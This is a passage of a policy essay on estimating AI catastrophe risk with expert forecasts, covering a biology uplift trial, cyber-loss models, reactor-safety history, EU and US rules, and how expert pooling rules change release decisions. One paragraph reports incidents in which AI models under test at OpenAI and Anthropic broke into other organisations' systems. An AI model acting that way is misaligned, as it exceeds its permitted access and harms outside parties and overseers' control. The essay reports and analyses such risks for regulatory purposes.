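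The result is imprecise. With four successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so the forecasters' 27% was clearly too high. For the internet group, the interval runs from about 2% to 15%, which includes their forecast of 12%. The result is also consistent with a sizeable effect of AI in either direction, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues, who had planned for much higher success rates, calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

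Other results suggest that the language models helped a little. Participants who had them succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, compared with 55% for those who didn't, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

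The two checks show errors in opposite directions. Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test but overestimated how much AI would help beginners do laboratory work. If an analyst had reacted to the first error by raising every expert's estimate of AI's effects, the laboratory forecasts would have been even further off.

### What the forecasters did with the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of opinion also narrowed.

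Such a small change is reasonable. The question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, which have little to do with whether beginners get help from AI. The trial supplied all the materials, tested the tasks separately, and used models from mid-2025, while the forecast is for 2028. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. For the same reasons, the trial is weak evidence on whether 0.3% or 0.2% is closer to the truth. Forecasters can be badly wrong about laboratory results and still estimate outbreak risk well, or the reverse.

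Active Site, which ran the trial, had wanted forecasters to say in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. Comparing such planned revisions with each forecaster's actual revisions would test whether forecasters reason consistently, without waiting for an outbreak. Suppose a forecaster says beforehand that a result showing no benefit from AI would halve her estimate, but leaves it unchanged when she sees one. Either she misjudged how she would react or something else changed her mind, and she can be asked which.

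The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. For the group with language models, their median forecast was a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that most of the forecasters had just overestimated the same quantity. They may have stayed too close to the 5.2% they had been shown. A new trial could settle this within months. It could also change the risk estimate, since the median forecaster would put the chance of a large outbreak at 1.3% if half the participants succeeded at the core tasks.

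### When cyber losses could test the models

Criminals attack companies every day, so researchers could in principle check the cyber models against real losses. Murray and colleagues took the capabilities of the best AI in late 2025 as the current level. That level is now out of date, since Mythos Preview has completed a simulated network attack that an earlier Anthropic model never finished. An analyst can use the paper's method to get a new estimate by entering a newer model's Cybench and BountyBench scores. If a model reliably solves every task in both benchmarks, researchers would test the "saturation" prediction, which is significantly higher than the late-2025 one.

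The losses for 2026 cannot test it yet, because the year isn't over and the FBI normally publishes its annual count the following spring. An increase alone would also prove little. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 26% a year. If that trend continued, losses would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to about $26 billion in 2026, even with no effect from the newest AI models.

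The FBI's total also covers much more than SaferAI's scenarios. The ransomware model that human experts estimated covers only firms with 75 to 250 employees. Suppose such attacks account for 2% of reported losses. If AI doubled those losses, the total would rise by 2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A proper test needs loss figures, perhaps from insurers, for the same kind of attacker and victim as the model.

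The risk models estimate the damage if attackers have full access to an AI model and defences stay the same, so even with matching figures, they don't directly predict what will happen. If losses stay flat, the experts may have overestimated AI, but it's also possible that criminals were slow to adopt it, safeguards stopped them, or defenders used the same AI models to repair their software. If losses double, the cause could be a flaw in widely used software or better reporting. To make the risk models testable, SaferAI would have to add estimates of how many attackers use AI and how fast defences improve, and publish a forecast of actual losses before the data arrive.

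Testing individual factors would be easier. Researchers can count active ransomware gangs and track the share of victims who pay, which the ransomware panel took to be about 30% without AI. The chance of breaking in is harder to measure because firms rarely record attacks that fail at the first step. The later steps are more promising because an incident-response firm could work out what share of intruders went on to gain administrator rights or encrypt files. Its figures would probably be too high, though, since clients are more likely to call for help after a serious attack.

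Another option is to test where AI helps attackers most instead of how much it helps them. The nine models suggest that AI helps more with getting in, running code and doing the final damage than with the other eleven tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue. A general rise in cybercrime wouldn't by itself produce that pattern. If investigators found attackers improving mainly at other tactics, Murray and colleagues would have to explain why, even if total losses matched their prediction.

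Researchers can test the baseline without waiting for new attacks. They can apply a model without AI to past years and compare the result with recorded losses, using different records from those that supplied its inputs. Jackson and colleagues call this *backtesting*. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incident data, and it could start with this test. If a model can't reproduce the losses from ordinary ransomware, there is little reason to trust its estimate of what AI adds.

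### What happened to the first reactor estimates

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when no American reactor of the standard commercial type had melted down. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a failed system to the broken parts or human errors that could have caused the failure. The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000.

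In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis said it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of US nuclear power plants, were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated the possible error. One difficulty was estimating how often safety systems would fail together from a shared cause. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 times will fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if the same fault always disables both. In some cases the study took the geometric mean of two such extremes, here about 1 in 32,000, with little evidence for that choice. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

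Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. The study was right about which dangers deserved more attention, even though reviewers had good reason to doubt its estimate of the total risk.

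The accident was also the first test of the study's total, one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors of this type had by then operated for roughly 450 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2% at the study's rate and about 20% at a rate of one per 2,000, so the accident favoured the higher rate by about 9 to 1. American plants have since operated for more than 4,000 further reactor-years without another core melt, which makes the overall rate about one in 5,000. That is four times the study's estimate but below its upper bound. With only one accident, the true rate could still be close to one in 20,000. Operators also improved their plants after 1979, so the later record comes from safer reactors than the ones in the study.

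Engineers could check their figures against tests of individual parts as well as against accidents. WASH-1400 assumed that an emergency diesel generator would fail to start about three times in 100. If 100 generators are each started once a month, that rate implies 36 failures a year. If there are 72, engineers know within a year that the figure is too low. Such tests let engineers base many of the study's inputs on observed frequencies, but they can't show whether the study combined those inputs correctly or whether one fire could disable several parts.

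Researchers can test some parts of AI risk models in the same way. They can measure how often people using AI break into a realistic practice network or keep a cell culture alive. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with the results of such trials before using those results to update the model. The order matters because once the model has been updated with the results, its estimates will match them automatically.

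Trials of this kind go out of date much faster than data on generators. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models were available. Attackers, unlike generators, also look for another method when the first one fails. And no trial can measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, or how many criminals will join a ransomware gang once the work gets easier. The reactor study's history is a good reason to test the technical steps, but offers no comparable way to test estimates of what people will choose to do.

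### The objection that the numbers have no basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by deriving it from similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking people to trust her judgement because of her record. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

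Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents. Using a different set of accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which is good enough for setting a premium. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have looked at extinct animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither is evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can help with an event nobody has observed. For example, astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to extrapolate to the rare large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

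These estimates rest only on forecasters' judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation unsupported by quantitative models.

They then argue that a good record wouldn't help, because it can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every probability exactly, but one never answers below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

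This overstates the difficulty. In the example, the forecasters answer different questions, and they would give the same answers to 99% of them anyway. If both answer the same questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand questions are enough with either score. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since that result would have only a 5% chance if they were right.

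Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection to track records, which is harder to answer, is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Similarly, a thousand well-judged forecasts about rare storms and bank failures would show that a forecaster can handle small probabilities, but they would be much weaker evidence that she can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

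The essay also gives two plausible reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. Its argument from the logarithmic score is weaker. That score imposes an unlimited penalty on someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an uncertain forecaster should answer near the top of her range. But, as they say in a footnote, the score rewards giving the mean of the range, which is the correct probability for someone with those beliefs.

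Defenders of these forecasts reply that someone who calls a risk "negligible" instead of giving a number is still making an estimate, and readers can't tell whether it means one in 100 or one in a million. One reader of the essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They answer in part that people who want restrictive policies have the burden of justifying their figures, which is a claim about politics more than about probability.

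Forecasters have also done well on some events without a close precedent. On the website Metaculus, the community's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. This supports using forecasts when the evidence is changing and the outcome will soon be known, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. It gives less support to forecasts of AI extinction, where neither condition holds.

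They also accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestone means something outside the test. In 2024 they warned of a large gap between benchmark scores and practical effects, and recommended studying how people use AI in their work. The virology test and the laboratory trial support this warning, since o3 outscored the experts on the test, but people who could use it in the trial did no better at the three core tasks.

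The critique applies to some scenario models more than others. Ransomware has thousands of past cases, and experts are mainly estimating how AI will change known rates, so incident data can gradually replace their figures. For an AI-assisted epidemic, trials can supply figures for the laboratory steps but not for the number of people who would try to cause one. Loss of control of an AI system has no past cases and no agreed list of steps to test, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies almost in full to estimates of its annual probability.

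## Using the figures in regulatory decisions

Companies and governments have to decide whether to release AI models long before anyone can check a risk estimate against what happens. Neither the European Union nor California has set a numerical limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe. The European Union asks developers of the most capable models to estimate that chance, but lets them give the estimate in words instead of numbers.

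### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, roughly meaning the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

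A signatory follows much the same stages as a risk modeller. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, gathers background evidence (the Code suggests expert panels and forecasts, among other sources), tests the AI model, and models how the harm could come about. Under Measure 3.4 it must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but the estimate need not be a number. The examples of acceptable answers include a rating of "moderate" and a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as percentages and sums in euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this step as one that "quantifies" probability and severity, which goes further than the Code's text.

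Signatories must also use estimation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". The list of permitted formats makes it hard to fault a company just for giving its estimate in words, although someone could argue that the "state-of-the-art" requirement will oblige companies to use numerical elicitation once it is good enough. A regulator would have a stronger case for asking how the company arrived at a rating of "moderate".

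Numbers matter even less when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it defines its own risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. It may add risk estimates to these definitions, but for the main risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, they can't replace capabilities. The company must then justify why the tiers keep the risk acceptable. An elicited probability would be most useful in this justification, since a capability test can't measure how much harm to expect on either side of a tier boundary. If the company concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. The company sets the limit and judges whether it has met it, but it must report its reasons and estimates to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

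The company must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Expert panels' errors on the virology test and the laboratory trial went in opposite directions, so they justify a wider margin but not a correction up or down.

Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. The actual dates become known within a few years, unlike the chance of an epidemic, so the AI Office could find out which companies forecast well.

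American state law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise the results. The law covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material". A company has to judge how likely a risk is to decide whether it is material, but it doesn't have to give a figure. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from deploying models that create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it didn't define that term numerically either.

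Company frameworks use similar language. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compares the cyber thresholds companies had published by the end of 2025. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled one. Meta starts from harmful outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, instead of capabilities. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had acknowledged cyber risk but not set a threshold. Two companies could get the same test results and still disagree about whether the uplift is "meaningful", because neither has specified how much more likely an attack would have to become.

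### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

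The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

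Some requests concern incidents in which AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response to the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

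None of these accounts mentions a demand for a numerical probability, or a model that the Commission blocked because of one. The Office is still finding out what happened. But questions about changes to a risk assessment are easier to answer, and the answers easier to check, if the original assessment contained a figure. If a company rated the risk of a breakout "low" before July, it can call it "low" afterwards without anyone knowing whether its estimate changed.

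At a meeting on 17 July 2026, described in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office and signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards because of what competitors have released. The Office accepts these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This position directly affects the estimates, because a company that wants to report only the risk its model adds to that already on the market will have to work hard to justify doing so.

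The Office must also be able to check what companies report. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment, and its *Call for participants* invites experts to advise it on evaluations. These efforts will help the Commission verify test scores, but not judge the quality of a company's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs.

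### Numerical limits in aviation and proposals for AI

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation, where each kind of failure that could destroy a large aircraft must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains the derivation. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which about a tenth came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That is one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them:

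$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Aviation regulators based this limit on an accident record, so they knew that passengers already tolerated the total risk. Meeting the limit isn't sufficient, because the regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable an engineer thinks that failure is. They don't ask for the probability of a software design mistake, but instead prescribe how carefully the developer has to write and test the software.

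An AI regulator has no accident record to start from, and would have to divide any total among companies as well as scenarios. Suppose a government tolerated a 0.5% yearly chance of some disaster from the whole industry. With ten companies and five scenarios each, an equal division would leave 0.01% for each scenario at each company. A regulator who instead applied the 0.5% limit to each scenario at each company would allow a total chance of about 22% a year.

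Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the decision doesn't depend on the risk figure alone, because employers have to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider limits on the estimated risk from AI. Their example is a rule that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They regard such a risk threshold as more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds,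 and base decisions about individual models mainly on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates became more reliable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can see when they are getting close to one. The Berkeley researchers want to estimate the risk with a Bayesian network, which they can update as test results and attack data come in, and they work through phishing as an example. They intend the results to inform decisions about release, safeguards and oversight, but they don't propose a particular limit or say what a regulator should do when the risk reaches a given level.

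SaferAI gives risk estimates the most direct role in decisions. In a framework that Siméon Campos and others published in 2025, a company first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then uses risk estimates to set conditional rules in advance: if a model scores above X on a test, the safeguards must reach level Y. The test result then determines what happens to the model, so nobody needs to convene a panel in the week before a release. But the rules can only be as good as the experts' estimates of how test scores translate into harm.

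### The same panel passes and fails

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.5% a year for the chance of a certain catastrophe. A company asks five experts to estimate that chance for its new AI model, and they give the same answers as the invented catastrophe panel: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. Whether the model passes depends on how these answers are combined. It fails under the arithmetic mean (2.3%) and passes under the geometric mean of odds (0.32%).

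Fixing the pooling rule in advance prevents the company from choosing whichever result it likes, but the company or its critics can still change the outcome by influencing who is on the panel. If the regulator has chosen the mean, the company can leave out the expert who said 10%, which lowers the result to 0.35%, and the model passes. If she has chosen the geometric mean of odds, a critic can get a second person who thinks the risk is 10% onto the panel, which raises the result to 0.58%, and the model fails. The regulator therefore has to specify who selects the experts, how many there are and when she may exclude an answer. She also has to know about every panel the company convenes. If a panel has a 30% chance of producing a passing figure, a company that convenes three without telling her has a 66% chance of getting at least one.

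How a scenario is defined can also change the outcome. With the mean estimate of 2.3%, a company could divide the catastrophe into five narrower scenarios that are mutually exclusive and equally likely. Each would have a probability of 0.46% and pass, although the total would still be 2.3%. To prevent this, the limit should apply either to a list of scenarios that the company can't change or to the sum of their probabilities.

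The result also depends on the baseline. If the 0.5% applies only to the risk that AI adds, and every expert thinks nine tenths of the risk would exist anyway, the mean falls to 0.23%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both the increase in risk and the total. It generally accepts a proposed change to a plant if the change raises the chance of core damage by less than one in a million per year. It considers increases up to ten times that limit only if the plant's total chance of core damage stays below about one in 10,000 per year. An AI regulator that also checked the total would catch a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

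Finally, the regulator has to choose which statistic of the distribution to compare with the limit. The NRC uses the mean to decide on plant changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered both the median and the mean when it set radiation limits for the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For the period after the first 10,000 years, it proposed in 2005 to use the median projected dose, but in 2008 it chose the mean and a stricter limit. A more cautious regulator could require 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below the limit. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, confidence that the yearly probability is below 0.5% is only 60%, so the model would fail under this rule even though the median is 0.3%.

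Setting two limits would make the decision less sensitive to these choices. If the regulator refused approval above 5% and granted it automatically below 0.05%, both 2.3% and 0.32% would fall between the limits, where the company would have to add safeguards or produce better evidence. The choice of pooling rule could still change the decision when a panel's estimates are near one of the limits, but this would happen in fewer cases.

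### How accurate the figure has to be

How accurate a figure needs to be depends on how it will be used. The table lists five uses in order of difficulty and what the published studies' own cautions imply for each.

| Use | What has to be right | What the studies' cautions imply |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking scenarios | The order | Saeri and colleagues present their percentages as summaries of expert belief, which suits setting priorities |
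| Choosing evaluations | Which steps matter most and are least certain | Murray and colleagues think their results can help with relative and directional questions |
| Comparing safeguards | Roughly how much each reduces the risk | Halstead and Righetti offer orders of magnitude, enough when one option is far better |
| Setting a threshold | The level of risk at each level of capability | Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to defend a numerical biorisk threshold |
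| Refusing a release | The level of risk from one model, compared with a limit | Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions |

If every scenario's estimate is too high by the same factor, such as ten, the ranking stays the same. Errors that differ between scenarios can change it, so rankings based on simulated experts need more care than they seem to.

Inaccurate figures can also be good enough for choosing evaluations, because a mistake wastes only a test. If experts disagree widely about how much AI helps attackers move through a network, and this step has a large effect on the model's total, that step is worth testing even if every figure in the model is wrong by some unknown factor.

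An analyst comparing safeguards needs to know how much each one reduces risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey, safeguards lowered the median estimate of annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If both figures are three times too high, the safeguards still remove about two thirds of the risk. The absolute reduction, which determines whether they are worth their cost, would be a third as large, but that may not matter for a cheap measure against a large harm.

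Thresholds need much better figures. Suppose experts put the yearly risk at 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.45%, 0.8% and 2% for five increasing levels of AI capability. With a limit of 0.5%, a regulator would allow models up to the third level. If the true risks are twice as high, only the first level is acceptable, so a twofold error has moved the threshold by two levels. The regulator can add a safety margin and move the threshold when trials produce new evidence.

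A refusal applies to one company and takes effect at once, and the company has a strong reason to contest it. The closer an estimate is to the limit, the more accurate it must be. If the limit is 0.5%, an error of less than a factor of two can put an estimate of 0.3% on the wrong side, while an estimate of 50% would have to be wrong by a factor of 100. In the institute's survey on the laboratory trial, the middle half of the estimates for a large outbreak spanned a factor of 200. With that much disagreement, a regulator can defend a refusal only when every reasonable pooling rule gives a figure far above the limit.

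### How agencies and courts have treated experts' probabilities

Government agencies have used elicited figures for decades, mostly for the less demanding purposes. In 2006, when the EPA was tightening its limits on fine particles in the air, it asked twelve experts how strongly such particles affect death rates. It calculated the benefits of the new limits separately for each expert, and the results ran from roughly $9 billion to $75 billion a year, against costs of about $5 billion. The benefits exceeded the costs under every expert's answer, so the EPA didn't need to know who was right. American law also forbids the EPA to consider costs when it chooses the air-quality limits themselves, so the agency used the elicited figures more to explain its decision than to make it.

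An elicited probability played a more direct role in the safety analysis for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. The Department of Energy had to include any event with at least a one in 100 million chance of happening each year. Ten experts estimated the annual chance of volcanic activity breaking through the store. In 1996 their pooled mean was about one in 67 million, with a 90% interval from roughly one in 2 billion to one in 20 million. The threshold was well inside that interval, and the department included volcanic activity. A wrong answer would have meant either some unnecessary modelling or an incomplete analysis. The estimate determined what the department had to study, but nobody had to approve or reject the store based on it.

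Even a ranking by experts can meet political opposition. In 2007 the US Department of Agriculture wanted to inspect riskier meat-processing plants more often, using risk scores based partly on experts' rankings of products. Congress blocked funding for the plan until the department's inspector general had examined it.

The European Food Safety Authority has published detailed guidance on eliciting experts' judgements and asks its scientists to express their uncertainty as probabilities where they can. It assesses risks but leaves decisions about products to the Commission and the member states. This separation lets the scientists report a wide interval without having to say what regulators should do about it.

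Courts have mostly asked whether an agency gave good reasons, and have seldom required a particular number. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene in workplaces because the agency had not shown that the existing risk was significant. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant and a one-in-a-billion chance clearly wouldn't be. Those figures differ by a factor of a million, so agencies still have a wide range to argue over. In 1983 the same court upheld the NRC's assumption that stored nuclear waste would release nothing, and told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

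The case closest to AI misuse concerned terrorism. The NRC had declined to study the environmental effects of an attack on a nuclear fuel store in California, partly because nobody could quantify the probability. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected that reason, since the NRC could examine the likely forms of attack and their effects without a numerical probability. Another appeals court later disagreed that the NRC had to study such attacks at all. The 2006 ruling suggests that an agency can't ignore deliberate AI misuse just because the experts' probabilities are poor, but it doesn't establish how far an agency can rely on those probabilities.

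In Europe, the leading precedent is a 2002 judgment about an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The EU had banned the antibiotic although its scientific committee saw no immediate risk to public health, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act before they have scientific proof, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk, and that they must explain why they depart from their experts' advice. An AI company that lost access to the European market could argue that a probability based on five experts' intuitions is hypothetical in this sense. The argument would be stronger against an estimate for loss of control than against one for ransomware, because no step towards loss of control has been observed often enough to calculate its frequency.

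### Whether a number should be able to stop a release

People who want regulators to use these figures point out that every release decision already contains a probability. Suppose a new model would bring society benefits of $2 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Releasing the model makes sense only if it raises the yearly chance of the catastrophe by less than

$$\frac{\$2\ \text{billion}}{\$1\ \text{trillion}} = 0.2\%$$

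Someone who approves the release is acting as if the figure were lower, even if they have never thought about it. If they write the estimate down, other people can question it. This is a good argument for asking companies for numbers but a weaker one for enforcing a limit, because the calculation shows what someone would have to believe without providing evidence that the belief is right.

The example also shows why a company shouldn't set the limit alone. If it would earn the $2 billion itself but could lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, the release pays off for its shareholders at any probability up to 20%, which is a hundred times the limit that suits everybody else.

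Critics' first worry is false precision. A rule that permits an estimated probability of 0.49% and forbids 0.51% treats the figure as a measurement, even though the expert estimates behind it may differ a thousandfold. Defenders can rightly reply that a term like "meaningful uplift" has the same problem less visibly, since someone still has to decide whether a model meets it. But people tend to argue about vague terms and accept decimals, so they can stop discussing a model's risk sooner when given a poor estimate than when given a vague term.

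The danger that interested parties will choose the panel is more serious, because changing one member was enough to change the result in the worked example. A regulator could draw the experts at random from a list that companies and their critics have had a chance to challenge. But few people understand AI as well as virology or cybercrime, some of them work for the companies concerned, and many of the rest may decline, as most of the specialists SaferAI approached did. Leaving the judgement to a company's own staff doesn't avoid the problem, because they are also a panel, chosen entirely by the company.

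Legal challenges would probably focus on the regulator's choices of method. A company could accept every expert's answer and still argue that the regulator should have combined them using the geometric mean of odds. Courts that defer to agencies on scientific predictions may let a reasoned choice stand, particularly if the regulator published it before seeing the answers. A rule chosen afterwards would be much harder to defend. Experts might also become less candid if they expected a company's lawyers to question them about their estimates.

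Using numbers can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. After a disaster, the experts can say they only gave their opinions, the analyst can say they only applied a formula, and the official can say they only compared the result with a limit. The EU's Code addresses a version of this problem inside companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An elicitation panel fits best in the support role. A named executive should still own the risk, and should have to explain a decision to release a model at 0.32% as fully as one at 2.3%.

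Using elicited figures to set thresholds is already reasonable, provided that the regulator adds a generous margin and revises the threshold as evidence comes in. The regulator has to set the threshold somewhere, and an estimate with published reasons is a better starting point than a phrase each company can interpret for itself. Refusing a release on the figure alone is much harder to justify while panels are as small and divided as they are now. A pooled figure above the limit could instead shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show, with a trial or a test of its safeguards, that a particular step in the scenario is less likely than the panel thought. The regulator would then rule on evidence about that step, and courts are used to reviewing decisions of that kind. The company would also have a reason to fund the experiments that the risk models lack.
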